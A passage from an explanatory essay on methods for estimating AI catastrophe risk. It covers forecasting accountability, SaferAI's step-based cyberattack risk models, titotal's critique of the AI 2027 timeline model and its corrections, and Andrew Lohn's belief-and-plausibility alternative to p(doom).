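Hickman also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was hard to predict from past cases. The estimate on Metaculus rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article predicting that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. Those forecasts could be checked within weeks, but humanity's survival until 2100 would not show that a 3 per cent estimate of extinction risk was too high, and after extinction nobody would be left to check the estimate of 0.38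 per cent.

Forecasters are easier to hold to account for nearer events, such as when AI will pass a particular test, and Narayanan and Kapoor approved of forecasting those. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little for policy because the question defined parity by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams.

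### Many small guesses or one large one

The dispute over SaferAI's models was narrower. One critic asked why SaferAI did not describe an AI system to its experts and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. The critic argued that if experts agree about every step of an attack but disagree about the total damage, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and SaferAI had settled that question for them. For example, its models leave out that criminals attack more often when attacks pay better and that firms spend more on defence when they are losing money, both of which an expert can allow for when estimating the total.

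SaferAI replied that experts found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily. Two people who estimate a year's total damage may be imagining different attacks. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from and where experts disagree. According to the experts' answers, criminals without AI are more likely to fail at gaining extra privileges on a computer they have entered than at moving from it to other computers. With the AI of late 2025, moving to other computers becomes the harder step. A firm could use this to decide what to protect, but it reflects only what nine experts believe.

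SaferAI cited research from 1988 to 1996 in favour of splitting up questions, but acknowledged that it was unsure whether this applied to its own models or whether the benefit survived once it combined the answers. It thought its main limitation was probably its reliance on two benchmarks, since experts had complained that some of the test tasks had little to do with the steps they were estimating. It is developing a more qualitative method for the risk of losing control of AI. It also agreed that it would be interesting to compare direct estimates of the total with estimates built from separate steps. If the same experts gave both, a large gap between the results would suggest that the model had left something out.

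SaferAI compared its work with the Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 estimate of the chances of serious nuclear accidents. The commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed most of the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults. Jackson and colleagues also drew inspiration from the study but pointed out that engineers can specify how a reactor might fail, whereas AI systems have general abilities and people use them in open-ended settings.

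The experts at their workshop listed problems that would remain even if every estimate in a model were good. Any set of scenarios covers only some of what could go wrong, so the total is probably a lower bound on the risk. That may be enough for comparing two safeguards, but an analyst needs an upper bound to call a system safe. Dividing a scenario into finer steps can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep changing their tactics.

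Testing the models is even harder. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but people build models of AI catastrophes to prevent the events that would test them. Even estimates of AI's effect on ordinary crime will become harder to check, because investigators will find fewer attacks made without AI to use as a comparison. Jackson and colleagues suggested testing parts of a model, for instance by giving novices an AI system in a controlled trial and comparing their success with the model's estimate. They also wanted modellers to record the evidence for each assumption, so that people would notice when the evidence went out of date.

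They saw a particular danger in using language models as estimators, because developers might then rely on AI systems to judge the risks of similar systems. They also did not want an organisation to help a developer with its risk model and later audit the same model. ORSA had shown why independence matters when it appointed a former Defense Department official to judge the missile debate. Some of them work for SaferAI or designed the rival Bayesian method, so they have a professional interest in the field's growth, but critics can still find plenty to use in their list.

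### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The group supported the date with a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examined the model's code.

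The group's simpler method extended a trend in the "time horizon", a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system with an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The group started from that figure and assumed that the horizon would next double in 4.5 months. In a little under half of the simulations, each further doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The times then add up to a finite total:

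4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the median forecast for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The table shows the effect of the curve alone, without the group's further assumption that AI speeds up AI research. The target is a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year.

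| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 58.5 months | 33.6 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 49 | 220.5 months | 44.7 months |

When each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, cutting the starting horizon 60 billion-fold delays the result by only 11 months. The choice of curve largely decides the answer, as it did when Quade and Boucher replaced a logarithm with a square root. The percentage also matters greatly, since the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months at 5 per cent and after 22.5 months at 20 per cent. According to titotal, the group did not explain why it chose 10 per cent, and at first it did not vary the figure.

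METR's data had 11 points, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, so the data were not enough to choose between them. One curve reaches infinity by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months by then.

The group preferred a more complicated method, which seemed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. But titotal found no such curve in the code. The forecasters had entered their own estimates of when AI would match the best human score, and these peaked about half a year earlier than the curve's estimates. The group had listed its estimates in a table, as titotal later acknowledged, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said the curve had informed them. Still, a reader could easily have mistaken the forecasters' estimates for the curve's output. Critics of the Pentagon's studies had made the same complaint about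 analysts who entered guesses into a calculation as data.

In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project answered that the nanosecond test changed the starting point but not the initial doubling time, which depends on it. If doublings become easier as AI improves, a far weaker system should start with far slower doublings. On the group's figures, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 200 months, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. This answers the test well, but it does not justify the 10 per cent.

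The group also gave a reason for expecting some curve of this kind. An AI system that does better than people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if anyone builds one, the horizon must eventually grow faster than by regular doubling. The argument does not show when this starts or how sharply the curve bends. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of coding. He judged how much harder it is to go from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, and his answer implied that each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. When he compared weeks with years, he got 30 per cent. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7 per cent, or 15 months at 30 per cent. For the next model he chose a median of 8 per cent, partly because 30 per cent fitted past data badly.

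The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing one bug made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Together with other corrections, some from a second critic, it moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The group accepted that many curves fit the data, but argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

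Enthoven had defended systems analysis in much the same way, and the episode partly supports him. An outsider could find the errors because the group had published its code, and the group changed its forecast. But the corrections came after the story had reached a very large audience, most of whom would never have read 300 lines of code.

The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had. Most of the change came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI, so the original forecast had depended heavily on the group's modelling choices. The group now told readers that only some of the numbers had an empirical basis and the rest were "intuitive guesses", which visitors to its website could change. In his own forecast, Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown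 mistakes and data shortages. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo mostly followed the model, although his intuition suggested an earlier date.

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again later in the year. Forecasters can at least check their predictions of AI progress against new evidence every few months, which they cannot do with estimates of extinction risk.

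### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who also contributed to Jackson and colleagues' paper, thinks a single probability is the wrong way to express what people know about AI catastrophes. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) separates randomness from ignorance. A gambler with an ordinary die faces only randomness. To add ignorance, Lohn asked readers to imagine a six-sided die when they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

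Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6 that the next roll will show one. Two sides definitely have no star, but the other four could, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 comes from the three unseen sides. Someone who assumes the unseen sides resemble the seen ones would put the probability at 1/3.

The same method represents an expert's opinion as three shares that add up to 1: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the share in favour, and plausibility is that share plus ignorance. Lohn calculates probability by dividing the share in favour by the sum of the shares for and against, which leaves out ignorance.

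| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert who claims full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who claims almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts could both give a probability of 25 per cent when one has weighed a full set of evidence and the other has hardly any. Only the second would expect to learn much from further research. Lohn therefore wants officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event.

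The extra questions might also show where two groups disagree. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent, 250 times as high as a group of sceptics did. Lohn showed that both groups could in theory have a belief of 0.05 per cent and differ only because the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against extinction. He did not claim that this was the case, and the groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for extinction.

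Belief and plausibility rest on judgment as much as probability does. It is easy to work out that half of a die's sides are unseen, because a die has six. But an expert who reports 99.6 per cent ignorance about AI is guessing, since nobody knows how much relevant evidence exists. Even the probability of a star depends on an assumption. If each unseen side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability is 1/6 + (1/2 × 3/6), or 42 per cent instead of 33.

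The result also depends on how the experts' opinions are combined. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15 per cent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, their combined belief is the chance that at least one is right, 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32 per cent. If the remainder is evidence against a catastrophe, a standard rule discards the cases in which the experts contradict each other and gives 4 per cent. Another rule counts those cases as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3 per cent and a plausibility of 32 per cent. Lohn acknowledged that such varied results were an important shortcoming, and that both his measures and probabilities were attempts "to quantify the unknowable".

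High plausibility figures could also mislead readers. A claim with no evidence for or against it has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 100 per cent, so Narayanan and Kapoor's alien landing could look urgent to anyone who saw only its plausibility. Lohn expected that large plausibility numbers might prompt stronger action on AI. Officials would also need to see the belief figures to know how little of the case for acting came from evidence.

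### Judgments without a calculation

Some people give their opinion of AI risk without presenting it as a model's result. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this bewildered experts, and that they themselves would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. As Hickman would expect, stating the number revealed a disagreement that the word "optimistic" would have hidden, but it gave nobody a reason to prefer 15 per cent to 5.

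Narayanan and Kapoor thought experts were turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turned back into vague fears. They preferred the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which gives a warning without a probability, and called it "admirably blunt" although they strongly disagreed with it. Such a statement doesn't rely on a calculation for credibility. But two officials could endorse it and still differ greatly about how much to spend on precautions.

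In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote for the AI Futures Project that he still gave some weight to his feeling that the full automation of coding was no more than five years away. He explained that his intuition had worked fairly well over the past decade and that his earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had rested almost entirely on it. Kahn and Mann would have called this an intuitive judgment, which listeners can only trust or distrust. But readers can at least compare the earlier forecast with what happened before deciding how far to trust the next one.
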